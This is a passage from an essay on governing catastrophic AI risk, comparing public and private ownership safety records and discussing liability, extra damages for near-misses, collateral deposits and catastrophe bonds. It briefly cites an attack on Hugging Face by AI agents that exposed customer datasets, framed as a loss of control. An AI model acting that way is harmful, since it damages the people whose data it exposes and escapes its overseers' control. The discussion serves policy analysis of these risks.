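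Public concern about radioactive material in milk and children's teeth eventually helped persuade the United States to sign a 1963 treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned nuclear tests in the open air. Fallout had harmed people on both sides, so each government gained from the other's restraint. The governments also gave up little militarily, because they could continue testing underground.

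### Are public owners more careful?

The treaty supports the main argument for state involvement: a government is responsible for its whole population, while a company can ignore people who cannot make it pay for their losses. That is why the state in the earlier example accepted a 10% risk of disaster and the company accepted 33%. Whether governments behave this way is partly an empirical question.

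Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned power plants (more than 3,000), hospitals (1,000) and water utilities (4,200) in the United States. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and 20% more likely to commit its most serious kind of violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations under the Safe Drinking Water Act than private utilities.

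Regulators were also 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that broke the law than private ones. Konisky and Teodoro argue that fines have less effect on a government because it has no shareholders and can pass the cost to taxpayers. They also argue that public managers can appeal to politicians instead of complying. A state-owned AI developer would have at least as much political influence over its regulators as a local water utility.

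The study is a limited guide to AI. The facilities it compares may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. Most of the violations were also routine, and a town that tests its water too rarely might still avoid a disaster that would kill its residents. In addition, the public owners were mostly local governments facing state and federal regulators, while a national government that owned an AI developer might have no regulator above it.

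Public owners have been safer in some other industries. In *The Political Economy of Coal Mine Disasters in China* (2004), Tim Wright describes how small township and village mines had several times as many deaths per tonne as large state mines. The large mines also had better equipment and more trained workers, so ownership may explain only part of the difference. Still, those advantages came partly from an owner that could afford to invest for the long term.

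The evidence on alcohol is stronger because researchers could follow places that changed from public to private ownership. *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn et al., 2012) reviewed studies of governments that gave up their monopoly on selling some kinds of drink, and found that sales of those drinks typically rose by 44%. A government that owns the shops can open them for fewer hours and avoid promoting their products because it also has to pay for hospitals and police. A government that owned an AI developer might similarly accept fewer sales to prevent harm.

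The state's purpose therefore seems to matter more than ownership. A public alcohol monopoly exists partly to limit drinking, and it doesn't need to outsell a foreign rival. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, was meant to increase production and stay ahead of one. A government that took control of an AI developer to make it safer could resemble the alcohol monopoly, but one that did so to beat China would more closely resemble the commission.

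Rewarding officials for safety can help, but it can also encourage them to hide accidents. In 2004 China set limits on accidental deaths in each province, and officials whose provinces exceeded them risked losing promotions. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that deaths fell more where provinces also rewarded city officials for safety. But an implausible number of provinces reported totals just below their limits, which suggests officials were manipulating the figures.

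Governments have sometimes restrained AI developers without owning them. ARI (2026), an American group that advocates AI safeguards, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly stopping releases of frontier models. The administration did not say what its criteria were, so these decisions could reflect concern for the public, fear of helping foreign rivals, or both.

### A catastrophe nobody escapes

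A guarantee only moves a loss from one party to another, so it works only if someone survives with enough money to pay and someone else survives to receive it. The US government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, so it could easily cover a $16 billion accident. A $20 trillion disaster would take four years of its revenue, and the guarantee would be worthless if everyone died.

A guarantee against smaller losses could still make such a catastrophe more likely, because a launch that exposes a company to small lawsuits may also carry a tiny chance of disaster. As in the earlier calculation, the effect is largest when managers think mainly about the lawsuits.

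Liability can deter a catastrophe only if the developer has to pay something before it happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil suggests that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion, but nobody could collect the money afterwards. A court could instead add $10 billion to the damages for a minor accident. This would raise the developer's expected damages by $1 billion, the same as the expected cost of the disaster.

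The attack on Hugging Face might be such a case. It exposed five customer datasets, so ordinary damages would be small, but a more capable group of agents might have attacked something far more important. Courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and developers would have a strong reason to hide minor accidents. Large penalties would therefore need to come with a duty to report every loss of control.

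Another approach is to collect the money before launch. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes that developers deposit collateral with an independent custodian. A company that deploys a powerful AI without a safety certificate would lose the deposit, even if nothing went wrong. With a catastrophe bond, outside investors supply the money instead and lose it if a specified event occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers towards stricter safety standards, since investors would charge a careless company more.

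Tan calculates that the deposit would have to equal the entire loss to both players, which no company could afford if the loss were global ruin. However, in his formula, a company forfeits the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If it forfeits the deposit for any uncertified launch, as he proposes elsewhere in the paper, a smaller deposit is enough. In his earlier example, each player loses 100 in a disaster and the AI has a 20% chance of being unsafe, so the deposit could be 40, the expected loss to both players, instead of 200. A company still couldn't afford the smaller deposit if the loss were global ruin, but the reduction might make the scheme affordable for disasters that a country could survive.

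The deposit deters a company only if it puts up its own money or money it has to pay for. If a government lent the deposit cheaply or promised to replace it, an uncertified launch would again cost the company little. A government worried about falling behind China could also order the certifier to approve the system. An American deposit requirement would not apply to DeepSeek, so it would work best if China had one too.
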